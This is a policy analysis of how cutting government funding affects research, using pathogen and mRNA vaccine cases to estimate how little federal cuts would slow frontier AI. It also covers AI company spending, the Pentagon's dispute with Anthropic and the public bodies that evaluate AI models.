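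Some supporters of tighter rules also fear that the vague wording will confuse matters further, according to a summary in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria. The government deliberately chose a broad definition to replace an approach based on lists. A list is easy to apply, but a broad definition can cover dangers that the list's writers did not foresee.

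A laboratory can lose its current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years if its scientists fail to recognise and report dangerous research, even when the danger was unexpected. Officials may count one researcher's violation against the whole university. The review body may check up to a quarter of the declarations in which scientists say that their work is safe. CDC officials avoided gun research because they feared what Congress might do. This policy states the penalty in advance, which gives universities an even clearer reason to discourage any project that might count as dangerous.

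Defenders of the policy can point out that most infectious disease research remains eligible for federal money and that the policy does not forbid developing vaccines and other medical products. Agencies can also request a faster review in an emergency. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, that he would rather see the government invest in safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting useful research (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

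As of early October 2026, the new system is incomplete. Agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to issue instructions to research institutions. The May 2025 suspension remains in force until both the instructions and the review process exist. A harmless project that NIH suspended in the first weeks could therefore wait about 18 months for its review to begin, and the review may then take up to 90 days.

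### Private and foreign laboratories

Both American stops had limited power over research that the federal government did not fund. In 2014 the government could only encourage scientists with other sponsors to pause, as BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) reported. The 2025 order gave officials 180 days, until November 2025, to produce a strategy for research without federal money and propose any legislation they needed. The July 2026 policy still leaves the subject for an interagency working group to explore.

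The government does have some indirect influence. A university that receives federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous or potentially dangerous work under its other grants and report it every year. The embryo rider, by contrast, let a scientist do forbidden work in the next room as long as the accounts stayed separate. Few American research universities can do without federal money, so the new conditions may affect them much as a regulation would. A company that does not apply for federal money faces less pressure. The policy urges it to adopt similar safeguards and warns only that not doing so may affect its chances of getting federal money later.

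The policy requires federally funded research abroad to meet American safety standards, which gives officials some influence over how a foreign laboratory works. They lose that influence when they end the grant. If another government then pays for the same experiments, the work continues under whatever rules that government applies. Ending the grant reduces the danger only if the laboratory gives up the research or if American money was making riskier work possible.

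### The mRNA wind-down

An mRNA vaccine gives the body instructions for making a fragment of a virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna first brought the technology into wide use during the COVID-19 pandemic, so large companies already had mRNA vaccines on the market when the US government began to withdraw funding.

On 5 August 2025 the health department (HHS, 2025) announced that it was winding down mRNA vaccine development at its Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds medical defences against emergencies such as pandemics. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. The department would start no new mRNA projects at BARDA but would let some final-stage contracts finish, according to ABC News' *RFK Jr. cancels at least $500M in mRNA vaccine funding* (2025).

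The total overstates how much current work stopped. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Cancels mRNA Vaccine Projects Worth About $500 Million* (2025) lists what happened to different projects:

| Decision | Companies and institutions affected |
|---|---|
| Contract ended | Moderna with the University of Texas Medical Branch, Emory University, Tiba Biotech |
| mRNA work removed from a contract | Luminary Labs, ModeX, Seqirus |
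| Proposal or call for proposals dropped before any award | Pfizer, Sanofi Pasteur, CSL Seqirus, Gritstone and others |
| Joint work with the Defense Department restructured | AstraZeneca, HDT Bio, AAHI |

Pfizer and Sanofi appear only among the proposals, so on this list they lost only money they had hoped to receive. But the total leaves out much of an earlier loss. In May 2025 the department had revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts*. That contract was worth more than the 22 projects together.

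The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that the vaccines did not protect effectively against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and influenza. Paul Offit, who directs a vaccine centre at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong" and said it rested on false claims about safety, AJMC reports. The department presented its decision as the outcome of a scientific review. By contrast, the SRC published Lighthill's criticism together with replies to it.

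### When the funder is also the customer

Large drug companies could afford to replace the money. The 22 projects averaged about $23 million each, a modest sum for Pfizer or AstraZeneca but not for a small firm such as Tiba or a university laboratory. Whether a company should continue a project depends more on who will buy the vaccine than on the lost funding.

Governments are the main buyers of bird flu vaccines until the disease starts to spread among people. They stockpile doses, while a company cannot expect many private customers for protection against a pandemic that may never happen. If the government ends a development contract because it distrusts the technology, the company would have to pay more of the cost itself to continue development, and expect smaller government orders later.

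The government department that cancelled the contracts also includes the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether a vaccine may go on sale, and the CDC, which advises doctors on vaccines. A company might reasonably worry that the same doubts would affect its licence application. The Food and Drug Administration judges each product separately, so a cancelled contract does not determine whether a vaccine is licensed. But investors dislike uncertainty, and a small firm that depends on them could lose private money because of the public cut. Replacement funding (*r* in the earlier model) might then be close to zero or even negative.

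Geron was in a different position with embryonic stem cells, because it could hope to sell treatments to patients whatever Congress thought of embryos.

The damage should therefore be greatest for vaccines that mainly governments buy. Hospitals and insurers would buy cancer vaccines, for which the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez considers mRNA a critical tool. The department also did not change its other uses of mRNA, according to BioPharm International's *Reaction and Fallout as HHS ‘Winds Down’ mRNA Vaccine Development* (2025). Companies have good reason to move staff and equipment from pandemic vaccines to cancer, or to look for buyers abroad. The technology as a whole might advance almost as fast as before while the world becomes less prepared for bird flu. Hotez also warned that the department was signalling that government might no longer be a reliable driver of medical innovation. If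 companies agree, they may ask for better terms before accepting the next emergency contract, even one unrelated to mRNA.

### Clarity, other funders and duration

| Stop | What officials had to decide | Who else might pay | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gun research | Whether a study would count as promoting gun control | Donors and universities | Rider since 1996, with research money again from the 2020 budget |
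| Virus pause of 2014 | Whether a project would make one of three kinds of virus more dangerous | Companies, donors and other governments | 38 months |
| Virus order of 2025 | Whether any agent might gain one of seven broad properties | The same, with new reporting duties for universities | 17 months by October 2026 |
| mRNA vaccines | Which contracts used the technology | Large companies and other governments | 14 months by October 2026 |

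Vaguer rules stopped more research. The 2014 pause named the viruses it covered and began with 18 projects. The 2025 order used a wider definition and soon led to more than twice as many suspensions. The gun rider's wording hardly restricted research, but officials who were unsure what it meant gave up nearly the whole subject. Vagueness is therefore useful to someone who wants to slow a field, but it also makes it hard to control which research is affected, as the tuberculosis researchers found.

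The mRNA decision was precise but still harmful, because officials knew exactly which work to stop and companies knew the government's opinion of it. The companies had more money than anyone who might have paid for gun research, which offers no product to sell, but they lacked a large customer for pandemic vaccines who did not share the government's view.

The temporary stops also ran longer than planned. The one-year virus pause lasted more than three years, and the policy due in 120 days took over fourteen months. Both stops continued by default until officials agreed on a new set of rules.

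## Who pays for frontier AI

Gun researchers had few other sponsors when federal money stopped, while James Thomson could derive human embryonic stem cells because a company paid for the work. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the work of building them) depends on federal research money even less than Thomson's work did. Four American companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets, mainly data centres and chips, and the whole federal budget for AI research would cover about two days of that spending.

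### Lessons from technologies that people left alone

People who hope to slow AI have looked for precedents among valuable technologies that arrived late or not at all. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. The Super Collider would not qualify, because Congress cancelled it mainly to save money.

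AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from three of these cases. Geoengineering to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented research on it. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build. Human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but ethics boards rarely allow them.

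Rules and social disapproval held back all three technologies, and cuts to research budgets played little part. The cases are therefore weak evidence about defunding, though they suggest that societies can pass up very large gains. Even that is uncertain, because it is unclear who would have received the gains. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which a power company can't sell, and a drug company might have earned little extra from releasing a vaccine two months sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt the comparison with AI, and expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering.

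The sums have also grown. When AI Impacts wrote its summary, annual funding for AI was around $100 billion, which looked small compared with the gains people had forgone in the three cases. Four companies' capital spending is now about seven times that amount.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) is more hopeful. It counts a decline in general AI funding as one way of slowing the technology, and argues that economic pressure to develop new technologies is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace also lists technologies that countries have slowed out of caution, including human cloning and genetically modified food.

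Cutting the budget of a risky field might be useful even if it delays a technology by only a year or two. Grace's essay quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a common objection, that such cuts are futile because somebody somewhere will develop any technology that is possible and powerful. Bostrom apparently rejects this objection, and Grace thinks people who make it often treat a limited obstacle as no obstacle at all. Grace's complaint is fair, but the length of the delay depends on how much money the government can withdraw.

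Fusion and spaceflight slowed when governments spent less on them, but they are poor guides to AI because they depended on public budgets and on specialised equipment that had few other buyers. Companies can use AI computers for many other purposes, and a government has no simple way to make private investors stop buying them. Penicillin is also a poor comparison with AI today, because nobody had invested heavily in it when it was neglected in the 1930s.

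Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, takes a middle position in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). He collected dozens of technologies that governments and companies delayed or abandoned, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He argues that people underestimate how often this happens because they forget the weapons that governments didn't build. His list includes Strategic Computing, a program that DARPA ended. This is a doubtful example of restraint, since the official who made the deepest cuts to the program's AI work thought the field had run out of ideas. Maas acknowledges that in some of his cases the sponsor thought the technology would not work or would cost too much.

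Maas also writes that restraint was easier in the past when a technology needed years of work before anyone could sell a product, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He finds these conditions absent or weaker in AI. Companies can sell each new model while they work on the next, and no single institution can end the research as DARPA ended its programme.

Another of Maas's examples may be more informative about public funding, although nobody involved was trying to slow a field. Early money and attention went to AI based on symbols and rules, which he suggests may have delayed neural networks by decades. If so, funders had a large influence on AI when the field was small and a few million dollars could determine which methods people tried.

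### What the federal government spends

American agencies coordinate their computing research through the NITRD programme. Its *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives the official figures for federal AI research, listing programmes devoted mainly to AI separately from AI work within other programmes, such as robotics or the analysis of large datasets. The table shows their combined total in millions of dollars.

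| Agency | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 1,270 | 1,265 | 748 |
| NSF | 825 | 890 | 517 |
| Energy Department, excluding its nuclear security agency | 408 | 560 | 449 |
| Defense Department, excluding DARPA | 483 | 531 | 394 |
| DARPA | 322 | 324 | 242 |
| All others | 603 | 622 | 473 |
| **Total (rounded)** | **3,911** | **4,191** | **2,823** |

The president's 2026 budget request would have cut federal AI research by a third and NSF's part of it by 42%. The administration was not trying to slow AI, since the same document says that federal research is meant to complement industry spending and help the United States achieve "global dominance" in AI. Apparently officials thought the country could lead in AI with a much smaller public research budget.

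The 2025 figure of $4.19 billion is probably a better guide to current spending than the request, because Congress largely preserved core research funding for 2026. The president has since asked for cuts again, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' article *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

Much of this money has little to do with frontier AI. NIH spends the most, 30% of the total, and over three-quarters of its share goes to programmes that are not mainly about AI, particularly ones for managing and analysing large datasets. NSF and DARPA programmes devoted to AI, which received about $873 million in 2025, are more likely to produce methods that a frontier developer could use.

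The total could also be too low. DARPA lists no AI work within its other programmes, but some of the about $731 million it spent on electronics research in 2025 may help people design better AI chips. The count also covers only research and development, not what agencies pay to use AI products.

### What companies spend

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital spending plans of the four largest data-centre companies.

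| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| **Total** | **over $640 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

The four companies spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. These quarterly results are unaudited and the annual totals are still forecasts, but the companies had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they are unlikely to miss the forecasts by much.

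Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of Financial Times reporting, says that SpaceX plans to invest $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027. The 2027 money is to go into its Colossus data centres in Tennessee.

Companies also build almost all of the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models released in 2025, using a list kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies made 87, universities made one on their own, and companies and universities made five together. The list is not a census, because Epoch AI chooses the models by hand for reasons such as setting a new record or attracting many citations. But a few doubtful choices could not explain such a wide gap.

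Capital spending is a poor measure of AI research because the data centres it pays for also store companies' files, run shopping sites and answer the public's questions with AI systems that are already trained. AI Impacts points out that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a data centre is training an AI or updating a search engine. Capital spending also leaves out researchers' salaries and electricity. Adding up the cost of training each model would be better, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data or training time they used for several of their largest models.

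### The federal share

The federal share of AI funding depends on which private spending one compares it with. The table applies the earlier model, with the same illustrative elasticity of 0.6, to a case in which the government withdraws all $4.19 billion and nobody replaces any of it.

| Spending compared with the federal budget | Amount | Federal share | Fall in output | Delay to ten years' work |
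|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI spending worldwide, projected for 2026 | $2,520 billion | 0.17% | 0.1% | 4 days |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 | $730 billion | 0.57% | 0.3% | 13 days |
| Private investment in American AI, 2025 | $286 billion | 1.4% | 0.9% | 1 month |
| A tenth of the four companies' capital spending (assumed) | $73 billion | 5.4% | 3.3% | 4 months |

The projection in the first row comes from Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* and covers spending of every kind, which is far too broad for this purpose. The private investment figure, from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, measures money that investors put into AI companies. It overlaps with capital spending because an AI company may raise money from investors and then pay it to Amazon or Microsoft for computing, so adding the two rows would count some money twice.

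The last row assumes that only a tenth of the four companies' capital spending supports research on new models. Nobody outside the companies knows the fraction, and a tenth may well be too low. The row also compares a narrow measure of private spending with a broad measure of federal spending, which includes NIH's medical research. If only the AI programmes at NSF and DARPA count, the federal share drops from 5.4% to 1.2% and the delay drops from four months to less than one month.

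A federal dollar may well do more for AI than an average dollar of capital spending, much of which buys concrete and cooling equipment. If it does ten times as much, withdrawing the whole federal AI research budget would reduce output by about 3.4%, measured against the four companies' capital spending, which is again a delay of roughly four months over ten years. That would matter to someone who values every extra month, but it is a short delay for ending all federal AI research, including the medical work. As before, the model leaves out the slower loss of trained people.

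The federal government paid for roughly 70% of university research in computer science and electrical engineering from 1976 onwards. For its present budget to make up the same share of AI spending today, private spending would have to fall below $2 billion a year. The four companies spent more than that on an average day in the third quarter of 2026.

Public spending on AI has long been modest. Stanford HAI estimates that the United States awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, about 7% of what private investors put into American AI in 2025 alone. This estimate appears low beside NITRD's figure of $3.9 billion for 2024, but the two sources count different things, and NITRD includes the AI part of broader programmes. Even double the estimate would be only about a seventh of private investment in 2025.

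### How quickly companies could replace the money

Total spending would keep rising after a federal cut even if companies barely responded to it. Between January and October 2026, the four largest spenders raised their combined spending plans by roughly $90 billion, more than twenty times the federal AI research budget. In October, Microsoft reduced its plan by $5 billion, more than that entire federal budget, because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity.

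Companies are spending to meet customer demand. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business grew by 39% in a year, to $46 billion in the third quarter. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew by 48%, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24), an Italian report on the same results. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) also describes demand for AI as strong. Not all of this growth comes from AI, but it gives each company a reason to keep building data centres, particularly if the company expects rivals to take any customers it can't serve.

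If a federal cut ended a project that a frontier developer wanted, the developer could hire the researchers within weeks, but it would have much less reason to fund the other projects that lost money. A company that sells general-purpose models may not care about a university's analysis of crop data or a method for reading old medical records. In the fields that Babina and colleagues studied, private sponsors replaced only about a sixth of the lost federal money. A cut to federal AI research could therefore seriously harm public-interest projects while barely affecting the most capable models, roughly the opposite of what someone worried about frontier AI would want.

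Private funding is also vulnerable. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, according to Finance.ua. A year later they were about $45 billion short. Microsoft still had money left over. The combined market value of the big technology companies fell by almost $900 billion after they reported their results. Alphabet's shares dropped 13%, partly because growth in its search business had slowed.

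The companies have begun to rely more on borrowing and outside investors. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, about $163 billion more than they would have available. If lenders and shareholders refused to cover such a gap, companies would have to slow down. Cutting the four companies' 2026 spending plans by 10% would remove $73 billion, about 17 times the federal AI research budget.

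A collapse in investor confidence could slow frontier AI in a way that an appropriations law cannot, much as disappointed customers ended the expert-system boom of the 1980s. But investors would withdraw because they expected losses, and they could return as soon as the prospects improved. The large companies could also fund their AI work from their other businesses for a while. LaC News24 puts the combined quarterly profit of seven big technology companies at about $142 billion.

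Because few companies are involved, persuading their leaders may be another way to slow the field. Grace admits to having little evidence but guesses that convincing the ten most relevant AI lab leaders of the danger would noticeably slow progress. Those leaders would then have to persuade investors who had paid for growth, or hope that their rivals slowed down too.

### State money in China and the Gulf

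Other governments may pay for a much larger share of their countries' AI than the US government does. SCSP (2024), a paper from an American think tank focused on technological competition, describes China's government as raising its research spending, subsidising computing power and giving companies training data. If China withdrew that support, it might remove considerably more of the field's money than Washington could.

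National spending on AI is hard to compare because the available figures miss a good deal of state money. Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026), a summary of the Stanford report, gives private AI investment in 2025 as $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. The Chinese figure probably understates the country's effort because of government guidance funds, which invest public money in industries the state wants to develop. Discounted computing power is even harder to count, since the discount may never be recorded as an investment.

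The number of models also suggests that $12.4 billion is only part of China's spending. Chinese developers released 30 of the notable models of 2025, and American developers released 50. If $12.4 billion were the total, China would have produced 60% as many models with about 4% of the money. American models generally use more computing power, so each one probably costs more, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The investment figure also excludes research that established companies fund from their own revenue. Alibaba, which has a large business outside AI, released 11 notable models.

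A hypothetical example shows how much the effect of withdrawing state funding depends on the missing figures. Suppose the Chinese state invested $12.4 billion, the same amount as private investors, and companies spent another $50 billion of their own revenue. The state's share would be about 17%, and withdrawing all of it would reduce output by about 10% if nobody replaced the money. If companies spent nothing from revenue, the state's share would be half, and withdrawing it would reduce output by 34%. Without better data, nobody can tell which of these scenarios, if either, is close to the truth.

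In the Gulf, governments own many of the largest investors, so the line between public and private money is less clear. Abu Dhabi's MGX, a state-backed investment company, has put money into OpenAI, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up an AI company called Humain in 2025. The totals are poorly known here as well, because announcements often describe plans for several years and may include money from partners or lenders. A headline figure can therefore be much larger than what a government has spent.

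Some of this Gulf money funds American developers, so a decision in Abu Dhabi could affect work in California. But a state fund that buys a stake in an AI company usually wants a return, like any other investor. If it sold its stake, another investor could buy the shares and the company would lose no funding. The company would have a problem only if the fund refused to invest more and nobody else would invest on similar terms.

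Only the governments that provide this money can withdraw it, and they would have to want to. Grace observes that countries with very different cultures have often become cautious about the same technologies, such as human cloning, without a formal agreement. A shared retreat from AI is therefore conceivable. But when the United States restricted its support for stem cell research, Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased theirs. A government that sees AI as a source of income or military strength has at least as much reason to do the same.

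## What frontier AI still takes from governments

Governments could matter more to AI than their share of spending suggests if they pay for something that companies need and would not buy themselves. For example, fewer than a tenth of the articles on embryonic stem cells were about deriving new lines, yet everyone else in the field needed those lines. If frontier AI depends on government in a similar way, withdrawing a few billion dollars could slow it by much more than the days or months estimated from spending totals.

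### Trained people and open research

Universities train many of the people who build AI models, and in the United States the federal government has paid for much of this training. In the late 1990s, over half of the computer science graduate students at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had federal support, according to the National Research Council. Federal agencies also paid for most of the research equipment that university computing departments bought. There seems to be no comparable figure for the staff of today's AI companies, many of whom trained in other countries.

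*Federal Research Investment and Innovation in Information Technology*, an article arguing for sustained public funding, points out that most new PhDs in computing go into industry. A funding cut would still take years to affect companies, because students already well into a doctorate would mostly finish it. If universities admitted fewer students in 2027, companies would start to see fewer graduates in about 2032.

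Companies could afford to pay for doctoral training themselves. If a student costs $100,000 a year (an assumed figure), 10,000 students would cost $1 billion a year, or about 0.14% of what the four largest data-centre companies plan to invest in 2026. Companies might hesitate because the students they fund could join rivals, but the leading developers already compete hard for researchers, so they would probably pay if a shortage became serious. They have less reason to pay for professors, and universities already have too few to meet the demand for undergraduate computing courses.

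AI may also reduce the need for new graduates before any shortage arrives. In the October 2026 prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company selling shares has a reason to make its product sound capable, although Anthropic made this statement in a list of risks.

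Public grants have also paid for some of the field's basic methods. The Defense Department, NIH and NSF all supported the neural network research of Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, according to Pyati's *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*. Pyati writes for an association of research universities, which has an interest in crediting federal grants. Still, the work clearly began in universities, and decades passed before it became central to commercial or military AI.

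Companies have contributed more of the recent methods. A team mainly at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, in 2017. A federal cut today would therefore probably have little effect on the models of the next few years. It might prevent the discovery of a method that no company is looking for, but people might not notice the loss until the 2040s. Smaller developers would suffer sooner than the leaders because they rely more on methods others publish.

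The American science cuts of 2025 and 2026 have not tested any of this, because Congress largely preserved core research funding.

### Computers, chips and electricity

Public supercomputers are too small to matter much to frontier developers. Britain spent £225 million (about $300 million) on Isambard-AI, a Bristol machine with 5,448 AI chips. Anthropic has agreed to pay a single supplier, SpaceXAI, about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computing capacity is available, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Isambard-AI cost about as much as three days of those payments. If governments closed their research computers, academic projects would stop within weeks, but commercial ones would continue.

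Chip subsidies involve much larger sums. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for chip factories in the United States, along with a tax credit that Congress later raised from 25% to 35% of qualifying costs. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, won $6.6 billion in grants for its factories in Arizona. It plans to invest $165 billion there, so the grants would cover about 4%, though the tax credit is probably worth several times as much. Without this support, TSMC would probably build more of its factories in Taiwan or in other countries that offer subsidies. Withdrawing the subsidies would hardly change the supply of AI chips at first, because chip factories take years to build. Later, chips might cost somewhat more, and the United States would depend more on imports.

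Governments also help supply data centres with electricity. In November 2025 the US Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to help restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's output for 20 years. Constellation is a large company that could have borrowed elsewhere, so the loan mainly saves it interest. If the federal rate is two percentage points lower than a bank's, Constellation saves $20 million a year.

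A general tax rule may be worth more to AI companies than any of the programmes designed for them. Since 2025, US companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profit in the year they start using it. They pay the same tax in the end, but later. If a company would otherwise have deducted the cost in five equal yearly instalments, the delay is worth about 3% of the price, assuming a tax rate of 21% and an interest rate of 8%. On $150 billion of equipment, well within the plans of the four largest spenders, that is more than the federal budget for AI research.

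Repealing the rule would immediately raise costs for these companies, but also for every factory and airline in the country. A 3% rise in equipment prices is also unlikely to deter companies whose building plans depend more on how quickly suppliers can deliver.

AI companies need the government's permission more than its money. A data-centre developer can buy private land and install its own gas turbines, but it still needs permits and usually a connection to a regulated electricity grid. Officials could stop a project within months by refusing them, whoever was paying for it. Restricting construction in this way would require different legal powers from cutting funding.

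### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

Governments also support AI by buying it. The best evidence of what happens when a government stops buying is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it thought that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S.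 District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treats these facts as undisputed.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Three days later, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but allowed up to six months for departments that needed to phase it out. Hegseth then announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He also said no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

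According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies stopped using Claude or began removing it. One business partner that had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

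Anthropic told the court that if all the restrictions stood, it could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected to the department, and that its total revenue for 2026 could fall by several billion dollars. Anthropic was suing the government, so it had a reason to give a high estimate. But even a much smaller loss would exceed the value of the agreement, which was at most about $100 million a year. Most of the threat came from Hegseth's order to other companies, because it would have cut off private customers as well as public ones. Anthropic said at the time that he had no legal authority for the order, and that the designation could cover only the use of Claude in work for the department.

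Two courts have reached different conclusions. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the designation. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Anthropic had also challenged a second designation, made under another law, in an appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend it, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September the court ruled for the government by two votes to one.

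That decision lets the department remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in military work, but it does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

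Even the judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the department could choose another AI supplier. A government can therefore lawfully stop buying from a developer, but courts may block it if it also tries to cut the developer off from private customers.

### What happened to Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's sales grew very quickly after the break.

| Period | Revenue |
|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion |
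| January to March 2026 | about $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | about $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the 2025 and third-quarter figures from the press. The other two are calculated from Anthropic's reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and growth of 45% in the third quarter. At the third-quarter rate, the full $200 million agreement was worth little more than a day's revenue.

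This growth does not prove that the loss had no effect, because nobody knows what Anthropic would have sold without the dispute. If the dispute reduced sales by $2 billion between March and September, revenue for the first nine months would otherwise have been about $35 billion instead of $33 billion, and the table would look much the same. The figures also miss some of the effect because of when the rulings came. The orders against Anthropic were in full force for only about four weeks before the San Francisco judge blocked them, and the appeals court did not uphold the second designation until the third quarter was nearly over. If a customer decided in October not to renew a contract, these figures would not show it.

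The slowdown in growth in the third quarter isn't good evidence of damage either. Thezvi attributes it mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals' at the time. The dispute may also have won Anthropic some customers who admired its position. A better test would compare its sales to defence contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work, much as Furman and colleagues compared stem cells with RNA interference. Anthropic does not seem to have published the figures needed. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, but companies list many risks in a prospectus that never materialise.

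The break is even weaker evidence about slowing AI as a whole. OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main rivals, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, so the department's money could move to another frontier developer. Parts of the government also stayed interested in Anthropic. In April its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic was offering for cyber defence.

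To reduce the field's income, the government would have to stop buying AI from every company. The companies could then sell the same models to banks and software firms, an option the makers of pandemic vaccines did not have.

### Safety research and public evaluators

Academics who study the harms of AI and officials who test new models for dangerous abilities depend on public money far more than the leading companies do. A general cut to AI funding could therefore weaken scrutiny of frontier AI while barely affecting its development.

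Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments pay for 20% of AI safety research but only 1% of the work on making models more capable. If they withdrew all this funding and nobody replaced it, the earlier model, with an elasticity of 0.6, implies safety research would fall by about 13% and capability work by 0.6%.

The government bodies that evaluate AI models are small. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and funds research on their risks, began in 2023 with £100 million and has since had a budget of roughly £66 million a year. Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The four largest data-centre companies plan to invest $10 million about every seven minutes in 2026. Closing either body would save its government almost nothing, but ordinary budget cuts could eliminate both,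 even if nobody intended to weaken oversight.

Donors and companies could replace some of the money. When the British institute launched a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control, its partners included Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. But private funders could not easily replace the institute's independence, because a company that pays for its own evaluation can choose the evaluator and may have a say in what the evaluator publishes. A private group would also find it harder to get the classified information that helps in judging, for example, whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

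Academic critics of AI face an additional risk, because officials who cut research often choose by subject. In April 2025 NSF announced that it had ended grants that did not match its priorities, including some on misinformation, a subject that includes AI-generated falsehoods. As far as anyone can tell, officials were not trying to slow AI or protect it from criticism, but a university group studying how people misuse language models was probably more exposed to the cuts than one trying to make the models run faster.

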